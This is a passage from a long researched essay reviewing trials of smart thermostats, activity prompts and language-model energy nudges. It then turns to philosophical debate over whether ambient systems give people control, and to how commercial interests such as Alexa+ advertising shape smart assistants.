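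Fifty-nine steps take less than a minute. Five such prompts a day would add about 300 steps if none of them replaced a walk the person would have taken anyway, but a 30-minute count cannot show whether they did. Someone who walks round the block at three because the phone suggested it may skip the same walk at four. The design also measures the effect of one more prompt on people who have already had many. The effect may have faded because people got bored with walking suggestions in general, or just because they had received too many of these. The analysis in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* excludes ten of the 37 participants because they had no interactions with the app.

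*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, by Spruijt-Metz and colleagues, describes the follow-up trial, HeartSteps II. Participants wear a Fitbit for a baseline week and then also use the app for 12 months. The software keeps randomising both the walking suggestions and the suggestions to interrupt sitting. A year is long enough to test whether prompts still have any effect after the novelty has worn off. But the trial has only one arm, in which everyone gets the app, so it cannot show whether people walk more over the year than they would have without it.

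Keeping people involved for that long is difficult. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, a later analysis of HeartSteps II, uses data from just ten participants, selected partly because less than 40% of their data on key measures was missing. This selection is sensible for modelling how engagement and walking affect each other, but it makes the results a poor basis for predicting what happens to people who stop using the tracker.

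Newer just-in-time systems are more sophisticated, but some have not been tested on real people. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a small language model that runs on a wearable device and reads signals such as heart rate every five minutes. The model then selects whether to adjust the room's light, temperature or sound, to wait, or to do nothing. This is close to a fully ambient just-in-time adaptive intervention, since the room changes and the person doesn't have to read anything. The researchers trained and tested the system on simulated people and left its effect on real people to a future field study.

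### Smart thermostats and their owners

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, the economists Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments with 1,385 California households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat. This was a much larger sample than the 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial. A randomly chosen group had a Honeywell model installed free, and the rest kept their existing thermostats. The new device let people set a schedule, control the heating remotely and compare their settings with a social norm. The researchers tracked all the households' electricity and gas use for 18 months.

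Official engineering estimates implied that these households would save 1.3% of their electricity and 4.0% of their gas. The thermostats actually reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Brandon and colleagues also looked for savings at particular hours, on particular days and in hot or cold weather, and found almost none.

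Nearly four million records from the heating and cooling systems suggest that manual overrides were the reason. The average schedule matched official advice on saving energy, although schedules varied a lot between homes. But people overrode their schedule 1.7 times a day on average, usually with a less efficient setting. In an invented example, a schedule that lowers the temperature by 3°C for eight hours a night saves 24 degree-hours. An override that raises it by 2°C for four hours cancels eight of them, so 1.7 such overrides a day would cancel more than half of the saving.

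When Brandon and colleagues compared only the households that chose efficient settings with the control group, they reproduced the engineers' predictions. They warn against treating this as cause and effect, because people who choose efficient settings probably differ from their neighbours in other ways. The result does reveal the assumptions behind the engineers' models, which compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an ordinary one that nobody ever turns down. In practice, people do turn down ordinary thermostats, and they also turn up smart ones. Ecobee, a manufacturer, likewise used a constant temperature as the baseline for its claim of savings of "up to 23%".

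A later experiment had a better result. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,133 Ecobee thermostats in Ontario, where electricity costs most on summer weekdays between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. In August 2019 the company encouraged 1,319 of these households, chosen at random, to switch on a feature that cools the home before the expensive hours and lets it warm up during them. Randomising the encouragement avoids comparing households that were keen to use the feature with those that were not. The households also did not know they were part of an experiment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour for the researchers.

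The feature cut the air conditioner's running time in the expensive hours by about 44 minutes a day, or 88%. Homes were on average only 0.20 to 0.25 of a degree further from the temperature their occupants preferred, and the discomfort was concentrated in the roughly one-third of homes where people were usually in during the day. Overriding the feature cancelled that day's saving, but occupants did this too rarely to affect the overall saving much.

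Several differences may explain why Californians undid the savings while Ontarians left them alone. Blonz and colleagues point out that the Californian thermostats were an early generation and that those households paid the same price at all hours. The Ontario households had also owned their thermostats for at least a year. It is probably also important that the Californian device gave people a better tool for setting temperatures and relied on them to use it frugally, whereas the Ontario software changed the settings itself. That software started at level 4 of 5 unless the household chose otherwise. Blonz and colleagues argue that the occasional overrides show people were not simply stuck with a default. That seems right, but a household that would have chosen level 2 and never checked the setting would be hard to spot in these data.

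The two results are also less contradictory than they appear. The Ontario feature was designed only to move cooling away from a few hours on summer days, and it saved a household 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, while Brandon and colleagues measured a home's entire gas and electricity use through all seasons.

### Advice written by a language model

In California and Ontario the device controlled the equipment, whereas a trial in Beijing changed only the words people received. After four weeks of baseline measurements, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students in university dormitories to one of three groups (*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*). For five weeks in the winter of 2024–25, all three groups received a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use through the chat app WeChat.

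- The text group followed a link and entered a code to read the report.
- The image group got the same report as a picture in the chat, which opened with one tap.
- The advice group got the picture plus personal suggestions from a language model. The model drew on a library of conservation tips and on each student's profile, recent use and earlier replies. It placed each suggestion in an everyday scene, such as the student's usual shower, and estimated what it would save.

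The advice group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than the text group (p = 0.014, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time if the messages made no difference). But the advice group's report was also easier to open. The image group is a better comparison because it had the same report in the same format, and the advice group used 0.49 kWh less than it did (p = 0.023). The image alone had almost no effect, so most of the reduction seems to come from the advice.

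The hot-water result is weaker. The advice group used 3.6 litres less per person per day than the text group, which could easily be chance (p = 0.087), and only one litre less than the image group (p = 0.627). Li and colleagues suggest that turning off an unused light causes no discomfort, while a shorter or cooler shower is unpleasant every time. This fits the thermostat results, in which people tolerated savings they could hardly feel.

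The electricity saving probably peaked early and then settled at a lower but still substantial level. Li and colleagues report the average saving up to each week, not the saving in that week, which makes any fading harder to see. The average advantage over the text group was 8.4 percentage points after one week and 18.3 after two, and then stayed between 17.9 and 19.3. If every week counted equally, the advantage was about 28 points in the second week alone and averaged between 18 and 20 over the last three. In a survey three months later, students reported little backsliding, but nobody was collecting meter readings by then.

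Participants copied their own readings from the university's website into the chat every day. Invented readings are unlikely to explain the result, because entries in a pilot study matched screenshots and weekly checks flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity figures that could be compared. But reading a meter every day is also a form of feedback. Even the text group used 14.1% less electricity than at baseline, although other things also changed as the winter went on. The trial therefore measures what advice adds for people who already look at their consumption daily, which most people don't. Li and colleagues also excluded 64 of the 233 students from the electricity analysis because too many of their entries were missing or invalid. The share excluded was similar in all three groups.

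Li and colleagues can't say which feature of the advice worked, because the advice group got longer, more specific and more novel messages all at once. The model cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in utility bills, though such models have since become much cheaper to run. The advice arrived as a chat message, so the trial didn't test ambient delivery. The same words spoken aloud at the light switch might work better or might just be irritating.

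### The results side by side

The table leaves out the stair studies that had no electronic display or gave too little detail to compare.

| Trial | People, place and length | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | People in one new university building | Logged behaviour over time | Significant change in logs, which people said they were unaware of | Pads could not identify who had changed |
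| Maan and colleagues | 57 people, mostly students; half-hour laboratory session | Feedback in numbers | 21% less simulated energy use | Nobody felt the temperatures they chose |
| Klasnja and colleagues | 37 adults with phone and tracker; 6 weeks | Same people without a prompt | 59 more steps in 30 minutes; 271 at the start | Counts only the next half hour |
| Brandon and colleagues | 1,385 Californian households; 18 months | Existing thermostats | Electricity −0.09%, gas +1.70%; neither significant | Volunteers with early devices |
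| Blonz and colleagues | 2,133 Ontario thermostats; from August 2019 | Households not encouraged | 88% less cooling time in peak hours | Existing owners who had agreed to share data |
| Li and colleagues | 233 Beijing students; 5 weeks | The same report as a picture | 0.49 kWh less per room per day | Self-entered readings, one winter |

The percentages are not comparable because each has a different base. A dormitory room in Beijing used about 3 kWh a day before the trial, so the saving of 0.56 kWh was a large share. The Californian homes used between 1.0 and 1.3 kWh an hour, or 24 to 31 kWh a day, so the same saving would have been about 2%. That is not far from the 1.3% saving that engineers had predicted for smart thermostats, which never appeared. A 2% saving is worth having across a city, but it is hard to detect in a single home, and a few overrides can easily cancel it.

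The trials give some support to the idea that systems that act for people change more than systems that inform them. The Ontario feature had the largest effect on its target, and people only had to leave it alone. However, no trial in the table compares an automatic system with a prompt that has the same goal. The difference could equally come from the tasks, since moving cooling by a few hours takes much less effort than going for a walk.

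### What the trials leave untested

None of these trials tested a voice assistant that speaks up without being asked, which is what companies are now selling and what Sal's alarm clock did in 1991. Recent studies come close, but ProAgent's volunteers rated help on recordings of their day, and the 2025 heating trial described earlier changed a real room for only a month. In *Living with Data*, Hu and Zhang (2025) gave older adults household objects that displayed how long they had been sitting. They describe people reflecting on their habits and talking about them with their families, which is useful for designers but does not show whether anybody sat less.

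There is long-term evidence for thermostats and printed signs, but hardly any for personalised prompts. The Beijing trial stopped after five weeks. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 trial in which chatbots talked with parents about the HPV vaccine. Parents' intentions to vaccinate rose at first, but the gain had disappeared after 45 days, and reported vaccination never rose. Long-term evidence may be scarce partly because designers seldom build for long-term use. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) reviews 134 interactive systems from the past 30 years, 74 of which support only momentary use. Akhtar chose well-known examples instead of a random sample, so the proportion in the whole field may be different.

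Effects on whole households are another large gap in the evidence. HeartSteps followed individuals. Li and colleagues enrolled no more than one student per room, but the meter recorded everyone's use, so the saving may include roommates who turned off lights because they were asked to, or who unwillingly put up with the dark. Brandon and colleagues measured the energy use of whole homes, but a count of 1.7 overrides a day could reflect one person changing their mind or two people disagreeing about the setting.

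The trials also mainly measured what their designers hoped to change. None of those in the table tested an environment designed to sell something, where the size of the effect matters at least as much.

A better trial would randomly assign whole homes to spoken prompts, a printed card or nothing, and run for at least a year. It would also randomise the timing of the prompts within each home, as HeartSteps does, to measure how their effect fades. It would then switch the prompts off and keep reading the meters, because a habit that has formed should continue without prompts.

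## Do people gain or lose control when the environment acts for them?

The Ontario households got cheaper cooling by leaving their thermostats alone. Long before such thermostats were sold, researchers were arguing about whether such an arrangement gives people more or less control.

### Supervising the machines or using them

The computer scientist David Tennenhouse argued for delegation in *Proactive Computing* (2000). He had directed information technology research at DARPA, the US military's research agency, before becoming a vice president of Intel. Manufacturers were due to ship more than eight billion processors in 2000, and only about 150 million, or 2%, would go into desktops, laptops and servers. Most of the others would sit inside other objects and deal with their surroundings instead of a user. Tennenhouse wanted researchers to plan for a world in which networked computers outnumbered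 people by a hundred or a thousand to one. Nobody could command that many machines individually, and according to the summary of his 2003 talk at Cambridge, the interactive model "will not scale" to them.

His other reason was speed. Antilock brakes react faster than a driver can, so they would be useless if the driver had to approve their use each time. Tennenhouse therefore wanted people to move "above the loop", where they would set policy and supervise while the machines sensed and acted. He called for technology that would keep large numbers of software agents under human control, but said that delegation, safety and accountability were beyond the scope of his article.

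An invented household shows how strong the argument from numbers is. It has 300 devices, each of which needs two decisions a day, and a resident takes ten seconds over each decision. That adds up to 100 minutes a day. If software makes the same 600 decisions and gets 99% of them right, the resident has six mistakes to correct, which takes six minutes at a minute each. In general, delegation saves time if

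(1 − a) k < c,

where a is the share of decisions that the software gets right, k is the time it takes to correct a mistake, and c is the time it takes to make a decision oneself. With these figures, even software that was right only 84% of the time would save the resident four minutes a day.

But no real household is like this yet. There are between two and three connected devices per person, and somebody with three would spend only a minute a day on the same decisions. The inequality also measures every decision by the time it takes, so choosing a fan speed counts as much as choosing a bedtime if both take equally long. The argument from speed applies to even fewer domestic decisions, because choices such as when to go to bed don't have to be made in milliseconds.

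In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, Yvonne Rogers (2006) rejected the goal of computing that acts for people and called for a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people". One practical reason was that studies of daily life, among people ranging from Alzheimer's patients to high-powered professionals, had found that what people do varies too much for software to predict what somebody wants at a given moment. IBM's BlueEyes project, which aimed to build computers that could "see" and "feel" as people do, listed among its achievements on its website a television that came on when somebody made eye contact with it. Rogers pointed out how annoying it would be if the television came on whenever a reader looked up from a book.

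Rogers's other reason would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. She compared Weiser's Sal to a Victorian aristocrat with invisible servants, and asked whether people would get worse at remembering, learning and thinking for themselves if they relied on their surroundings to do these things for them. She wanted technology to extend what people do. In the Ambient Wood project, for example, children explored a woodland with handmade devices that played the sounds of biological processes and displayed images of organisms. Cook's Collage, another system she describes, displays photographs of a cook's most recent actions. Someone with a poor memory who gets distracted can still do the cooking themselves, using the photographs to work out whether they have already added an ingredient.

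Rogers thought context-aware systems would probably succeed only in highly constrained settings. Still, one of the three uses she recommended for the technology was persuading people to change their habits. She and Tennenhouse both expected computers to affect what people do, but they disagreed about whether the person or the computer should take the final action.

### Three gains and four losses

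Advocates of ambient intelligence promised that people would gain more control over their surroundings by handing control to machines. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2006) systematically analysed whether people would gain more control than they gave up.

He found three ways in which people gain control. The environment may become easier to command, like a stereo that starts at a snap of the fingers. It may give people detailed information that helps them act more successfully. Or it may do what they want without any action on their part, which frees them from tedious routines. He also found four ways in which they lose it:

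- The object misreads the person or the situation and does something they do not want.
- It does the right thing eventually, but only after the person has negotiated with it or corrected it. Brey adds that people may feel uneasy about overruling a device that is meant to understand their needs, and may spend time learning how it works in order to outsmart it.
- It serves somebody else as well, such as a firm with something to sell.
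- Other people use the data it collects to gain power over the person.

The first two losses and the third gain all arise because the object acts without an instruction. A stereo that waits for a snap of the fingers can misdetect the sound, but it doesn't infer what its owner needs. People could therefore have the first two gains with little risk of the first two losses, and would have to accept more of that risk only when they want the environment to act unasked.

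Brey connects these gains and losses with two kinds of freedom, which correspond roughly to user agency and personal autonomy. The first is the freedom to act without obstruction, which an object reduces when it acts against people's wishes. The second is the freedom to form one's own goals and make one's own decisions, which an object can reduce by telling people what they need, even when they do as they please. (Brey borrows the labels "negative" and "positive" freedom from Isaiah Berlin but swaps them after defining them, so the claims are clearer without them.) He allows that a correct inference can also help people understand themselves. But he thinks that somebody who always defers to the machine's judgement has, in a way, acquired a master, even if the machine does whatever they tell it to.

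### Too stupid or too clever

Advocates replied that good design would prevent these losses. Brey thought this unlikely, and argued that people lose control whether a machine guesses their wishes badly or well. A machine that guesses badly will keep acting against its owner's wishes, while one that guesses very well may rely on algorithms so complex that it cannot explain its conclusions. If it infers that its owner wants 200 bottles of Chardonnay, and she is fairly sure that she doesn't, she has to distrust either the machine or herself.

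Rogers's first premise was that machines would often guess badly. Accurate guessing seemed to require a kind of AI that did not exist in 2006, and Rogers cited philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who had argued that computers lack a true understanding of situations. This premise is now much weaker. By 2026, a model in a pair of glasses could interpret an ordinary scene and help with problems that nobody had programmed it to handle. It could usually distinguish Rogers's reader from somebody who has sat down to watch television. Philosophers can still dispute whether the model understands the scene, but the answer has little effect on how often it turns on the television at the wrong moment.

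Brey's other reasons for doubt have held up better. People often struggle to work out what they want, they cannot foresee their preferences in every situation, and their preferences change. The ProAgent experiment fits this, since the wearer's stored preferences improved the timing of its help far more than a larger model did. A system can fill some of these gaps by asking. But a woman watching a film may not have decided whether to finish it, and no sensor can detect a decision she has not made. If the system predicted that she would stop and turned the film off, it would have replaced her decision, even if the prediction was correct.

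The second half of the dilemma leaves out some ordinary cases. Drivers trust antilock brakes because of their record, though few could explain the algorithm. A system can also be opaque in one part and readable in another. ProAgent stores preferences as plain sentences, so a wearer could find out that it describes her as price-sensitive and object, even though nobody can follow every calculation the model makes using that sentence. However, a good record is harder to establish for decisions about bedtime than for brakes. Engineers can measure stopping distances with and without antilock brakes, but nobody will find out whether this woman would have been happier if she had finished the film.

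### Feeling in control

In an early experiment in 2003, Barkhuus and Dey used mobile phone applications to study how much control people feel they have. They compared three levels of interactivity, and *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes their definitions. With personalisation, for example, the user sets the phone's ringer to be silent in meetings. With passive context awareness, the phone reports that its owner seems to be in a meeting and lets her decide what to do. With active context awareness, the phone silences itself.

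People felt less in control with either kind of context awareness than with personalisation, but still preferred the context-aware applications. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will give up some control if they get something useful enough in return.

The passive version also made people feel less in control, which is surprising because the user still makes every decision. Perhaps people care who raises a subject, and when. The preference is also easier to interpret for a phone than for a house. If a phone silences itself by mistake, its owner misses a call, whereas a house that sets the heating wrong can leave everyone in it cold.

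### Living with a learning thermostat

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) is the closest study of people living with a device that learns. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the original Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. People in ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest built a heating and cooling schedule from about a week of its owners' adjustments and kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an energy-saving temperature.

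Most participants liked it. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the setting. With the new one, she could adjust the temperature from her phone. Another participant saw from the energy record that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the temperature by one degree. It then ran for six or seven hours. He didn't mind being slightly less comfortable because it was his "conscious decision". The woman gained a device that was easier to command and the man gained useful information, which are the first two of Brey's gains.

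His third gain, in which the device acts by itself, was much less reliable. Yang and Newman list nine participants who said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, many of whom kept regular hours. Eight others said the learning did not work well. One man was content with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so he turned the temperature down, and the thermostat treated the change as a new routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" for changing the temperature back after he had set it for the evening.

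The Nest had recorded these adjustments correctly but had no information about the reasons. A language model with access to the family calendar could probably have worked out that the daughter's visit was temporary. Yang and Newman doubted that more data would solve the whole problem, because some behaviour is unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggested letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, but acknowledged that people may not know at the time that it is one.

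Participants also had trouble understanding what the thermostat was doing. One man working at home noticed that the room had reached about 80°F (27°C) because the motion sensor had failed to detect him. He turned the feature off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours in case it was still on. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out. The same feature might have prevented this, but he didn't trust it enough to turn it back on. Another man deleted some temporary settings that the Nest had learned, and it then seemed to stop learning. He couldn't find out why, and said it was "probably my fault".

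The sample limits what these results show about other households. The main user in 18 of the 19 homes was a man, and the participants were mostly affluent, technically skilled and interested in gadgets. They had chosen to pay $249 for the device when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Such people were probably more willing than most to experiment with a faulty schedule and better able to correct it. In most homes Yang and Newman interviewed only the main user, so there is little evidence about how the others felt. One man kept control of the temperature by setting the schedule by hand, because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature unnecessarily high or low.

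### Stronger tools and weaker skills

Most of the newer evidence comes from studies of assistants that respond only when asked. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work between April and June 2025. Participants most often said they felt more able to shape their lives. One had fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part from a photograph, and another felt better able to question the clinicians treating his autistic son.

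Mistakes did little to change this. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors and repeatedly got the reply that it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her so much in other ways. Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust in a system's accuracy does not explain how much people use it. Continued use is therefore a poor test of Brey's first loss, since people may keep a device that often gets things wrong.

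Many participants also worried about becoming dependent. One man who used AI to analyse data had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and feared that he was "getting dumb". Rogers raised this question in 2006, but the study could not answer it because it recorded what people felt about their abilities and did not test those abilities. Everyone in the study was a daily user, so it would have missed people who had quit because they felt they were losing control.

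Chatbot users also decide when to begin, so the gains they feel may not carry over to a house that acts first. The ProAgent volunteers did judge unrequested help, but from recordings. Feelings of control would be incomplete evidence in any case. The occupants of the hypothetical house that drifted to 18°C would have reported no loss of control, while the man who kept walking past his thermostat had already switched the feature off and still doubted that this had solved the problem.

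### Freedom as a way of dealing with influence

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek doubts that people and technology are separate parties competing for control. In *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, Verbeek (2009) argues that smart environments challenge the usual ways of dividing roles between people and technology. In *Technology Panel Intervention*, he says that people used older technologies and could keep some independence from them, but are immersed in a smart environment. He calls technologies mediators, meaning that they help shape what people perceive, what they do and which choices they face.

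One of Verbeek's examples is the ultrasound scan, which can reveal a serious condition before birth. The parents then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They would not face this decision without the scan, although the scanner does not make it for them. Ignoring the result does not return them to their earlier position, because continuing the pregnancy is now a choice too.

If technology always shapes action in this way, freedom cannot mean the absence of influence. Verbeek draws on Michel Foucault's late work, which treats freedom as a practice. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* describes this practice as questioning the conditions of one's existence and engaging with them critically and creatively. By this standard, a woman can be free in a house full of devices that influence her if she examines that influence and has a part in changing it.

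Verbeek and Brey would therefore disagree about some of the Nest's owners. One owner's first week of adjustments produced a "crazy" schedule, so he erased it and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, to avoid teaching the thermostat anything unintended. Brey counts the effort of outsmarting a device as a loss of control, but Verbeek could count it as freedom in practice, since the man had worked out how the thermostat influenced his home and changed how he used it. However, his approach worked only as long as his understanding of the thermostat was roughly right, and he was also the owner who later found that it had stopped learning and blamed himself.

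Verbeek's view is a good reply to anyone who compares a smart house with a life free of influence, but it is less helpful for deciding when an influence has gone too far. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* accepts that technology mediates human action but doubts that an adequate theory of mediation will lead to adequate ethical views. The practice Verbeek describes also depends on people noticing the influence, which is hard when it comes from their surroundings. In *Technological environmentality*, Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek (2019) acknowledge that the theory of mediation does not adequately account for environmental technology by itself, and they combine it with a theory of how people engage with their surroundings.

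### Acting before there is an intention

Another group of philosophers has asked whether a smart environment could be part of its occupant's mind. The idea goes back to 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York when he wants to visit, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They set conditions, including that the object is reliably at hand and that the person more or less automatically accepts the information in it, and other philosophers have since proposed more.

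White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, point out that smart environments fit these conditions poorly. Otto has to open his notebook and read it, but an ambient system is designed to act before its occupant has to do anything, as a car does when it unlocks at its owner's approach. The system's software may also detect patterns in the occupant's health, sleep and work that are too complex for her to find herself.

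White and colleagues describe ambient systems as influencing people before they make a choice. Of the many things a person could do at any moment, only a few stand out, such as reaching for a cup of coffee, and an ambient system changes which ones do. They imagine Utto, who works from home and suffers from stress. His system slows his incoming email while he is concentrating, moves difficult tasks away from predicted dips in his energy, pays his bills, and makes frivolous online shopping more awkward. When his stress is severe, it alters the rhythm and colour of the lighting. It also makes suggestions that he can accept or reject, such as taking a supplement, but much of its influence comes from making some things easier to do and others harder, without giving him any advice.

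White and colleagues conclude that these systems extend a person's allostatic control. Allostasis is how the body regulates itself by anticipating its needs, as when people get hungry before they run short of energy. White and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly works to reduce uncertainty, and argue that the boundary of the mind shifts as people connect with different resources. On this account, a well-designed house that acts before Utto has formed an intention is not necessarily overruling him, because it can be one of the processes by which he regulates himself, most of which he is unaware of anyway.

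This account describes something real, since people also don't decide when to feel hungry. But Utto and the system that helps him are imaginary. White and colleagues cite studies of individual techniques, such as using patterns in a space to change how fast people walk, but these fall far short of showing that a whole house could reduce anyone's stress. The account also does not settle whose goals the system serves. Otto wrote his notebook himself and can cross out an entry, whereas a company trained the software in Utto's walls. Nor do people necessarily accept an influence because it is part of their mind. A craving is part of a smoker's mind, but it can still work against the smoker's autonomy.

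### A house that decides when its occupant goes to bed

Suppose the woman with the bedtime prompt moves to a house without one. The house uses data from her wristband, her calendar and her past nights to estimate when she should sleep. About an hour before then, it starts dimming the lights, cooling the living room and holding back her messages, too gradually for her to notice. It doesn't lock anything, and she can bring the lights back up with a voice command. On most nights she feels tired and goes to bed, but couldn't say when she decided to.

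She may lose the skill of noticing that she is tired and stopping. Tennenhouse could call this a good trade, because setting a policy, such as eight hours of sleep before a working day, leaves her more attention for other things. But some evenings her bedtime deserves her attention, for example when a friend needs to talk. Rogers would probably prefer to show her a record of her recent sleep alongside notes on how she felt each day, and leave the decision to her. She would get practice only if she kept looking at the display, and most of the Nest's owners became less attentive to their energy records once the schedule had settled.

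A fortnight in a hotel would reveal a lot about her skill. If she kept to her usual hours, the house would have trained her, or at least done no harm. If she stayed up until two every night, it would have replaced a skill or made up for one she never had. She would learn how much she depends on the house, and so how much trouble she would be in if the service closed down. The result would not determine whether she should keep using the house, since Otto would be lost without his notebook and nobody concludes that he should give it up.

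The extended-mind account is most persuasive for habits. Someone with a regular bedtime no longer decides each night when to go to bed, and few people would say that the routine controls them. A house that adjusts the lights and heating automatically could be seen as another such habit. But a person's own routines change through what they do and what happens to them, while the house's routine could also change overnight because of a software update.

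Verbeek could add that her evenings were never free of influence. Electric light and late-night television already kept her up, so the house replaces one set of influences with another. She could exercise her freedom by turning the system off for a week now and then and keeping only the parts she missed. The gradual dimming makes her less likely to think of this. If the television went off at 10:30, she would be annoyed and start to ask questions, but a slow change in the light gives her no particular moment to ask them.

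The views differ most over responsibility. Suppose she has promised to stay awake one night for a call from her sister, who is waiting for a medical result. She forgets to tell the house, falls asleep at ten, and misses the call. If she is the supervisor in Tennenhouse's sense, the mistake seems to be hers, because she set the policy and did not make an exception. Blaming her is fair only if she had a real chance to foresee what would happen. People above the loop can easily end up taking the blame for things they could not observe, like the man whose thermostat had stopped learning.

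The extended-mind account could lead to the same verdict for a different reason. If the house is part of her mind, falling asleep was her own lapse, like forgetting an appointment. White and colleagues mention that some philosophers would also require the person to be in some sense responsible for the contents of the external resource. She did not write the model of her sleep and cannot read it, so under that condition the house would not be part of her mind, and this argument for blaming her would fail.

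Brey's dilemma shifts some responsibility away from her, since he worries about machines that nobody can hold accountable. On Verbeek's view, the designers bear some of it, because if technologies embody moral choices, somebody chose to make the dimming too gradual to notice. They presumably did so because a noticeable change would have roused her a little and worked less well. That choice removed the moment when she might have remembered her sister. If the speaker had announced at nine that the lights were about to dim, she would have had a decision to make, and it would be fair to hold her responsible for it.

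## Whose interests does a smart environment serve?

The imaginary house that put its occupant to bed at the wrong moment was meant to help her, and nobody profited from her sleep. Other people and companies usually have a stake in devices on sale. In a rented flat, the landlord may have bought a thermostat that responds to the tenant's movements. A former flatmate may still hold the account that controls it, the manufacturer can change its software overnight, and a utility may pay for the right to adjust it on hot afternoons. If it has a screen, an advertiser may pay for space there. Only the tenant lives with the result, but they may have the least control over the thermostat.

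A company can add its own interests to a calculation like Horvitz's. Suppose a television's assistant gives each film a score of

u + λr,

where u is how much the viewer would enjoy the film, r is what the company earns if she picks it, and λ is the weight the company puts on its earnings. Film A would give her 8 units of enjoyment and earn nothing. Film B would give her 7 and earn 3. The assistant recommends B whenever λ is above one third, because 7 + 3λ is then more than 8. She watches a film she likes slightly less and has little chance of noticing, since B is a perfectly good suggestion. Her loss on any one evening is also limited, because it can never exceed λ times the difference in earnings. Across many evenings and many homes, it could still add up to a lot.

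### The bathroom mirror

Brey thought that a smart object could in principle serve only its user, but that this was unlikely in practice. Companies were developing ambient intelligence partly because it promised new ways to learn about customers and sell to them. They could influence an object's conclusions during its design, or later over the network. An object that people already trusted would also be more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement.

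In an example Brey wrote in 2006 and set ten years ahead, a bathroom mirror greets a man called George. It reminds him of his dentist's appointment, says that he and his wife look tired, and recommends eight days in Hawaii. It has already checked with his employer's software that he can take the time off. A travel company will charge him $900 if he presses "yes" within ten minutes.

Commercial interest influences which of George's needs the mirror brings up and which remedies it offers, even if everything it tells him is true and the holiday is a bargain. The mirror doesn't suggest going to bed earlier, which would cost George nothing and earn the travel company nothing. Brey expected smart objects in general to highlight the needs that somebody could make money from and play down the rest.

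Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) announced a similar kind of selling in June 2026 for the Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen. In the company's example, someone hungry on a Friday night asks Alexa+ for dinner ideas and sees an advertisement for Papa Johns. Alexa+ has details of their favourite toppings from past conversations, offers a large pepperoni "for a relaxing night in", and places the order without the customer leaving the advertisement.

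This is milder than the mirror because the customer raised the subject of dinner, and Amazon's description includes no countdown or remarks about anyone's face. But it combines the two things that worried Brey. The assistant uses information it collected while helping the customer to make a sales pitch, and it delivers the pitch in the same voice it uses to confirm a kitchen timer.

A more extreme idea of the time was "silent commerce", the consultancy Accenture's name for objects that buy things automatically. Bohn, Coroama and Rohs (2004), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing*, cite Accenture's examples of a photocopier that orders paper and a Barbie doll that compares its wardrobe with the clothes around it and buys more, possibly without its owner's knowledge. Amazon's Auto-Buy, described in Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper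 into AI-powered shopping* (2026), buys a product once it reaches a target price. A purchase made by that rule is easier to explain afterwards than the doll's choice of clothes. Bohn and colleagues were more concerned about purchases that neither the programmer nor the owner could explain, such as a fridge ordering far too much food. They expected manufacturers to use the small print to make customers liable for such purchases, and doubted that courts would accept this.

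### What the assistants advertise

Amazon introduced advertising to Alexa+ in steps. In August 2025, *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) told advertisers that people who asked for product recommendations on an Echo Show would get a mix of sponsored and unsponsored options. Two months later, *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI* (2025) announced a sponsored tile beside the ordinary results for requests such as "show me comedy movies". By June 2026, Amazon was automatically enrolling existing advertising campaigns in Alexa+ conversations, according to its announcement *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). That announcement describes a customer telling Alexa they need the best lamp for their child's room as "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment".

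A parent who asks for the best lamp presumably wants the best one, but cannot tell from the answer whether a sponsored lamp would have been included without the payment. The sponsored lamp may be just as good, and a small manufacturer with a fine product may have no other way to reach that parent.

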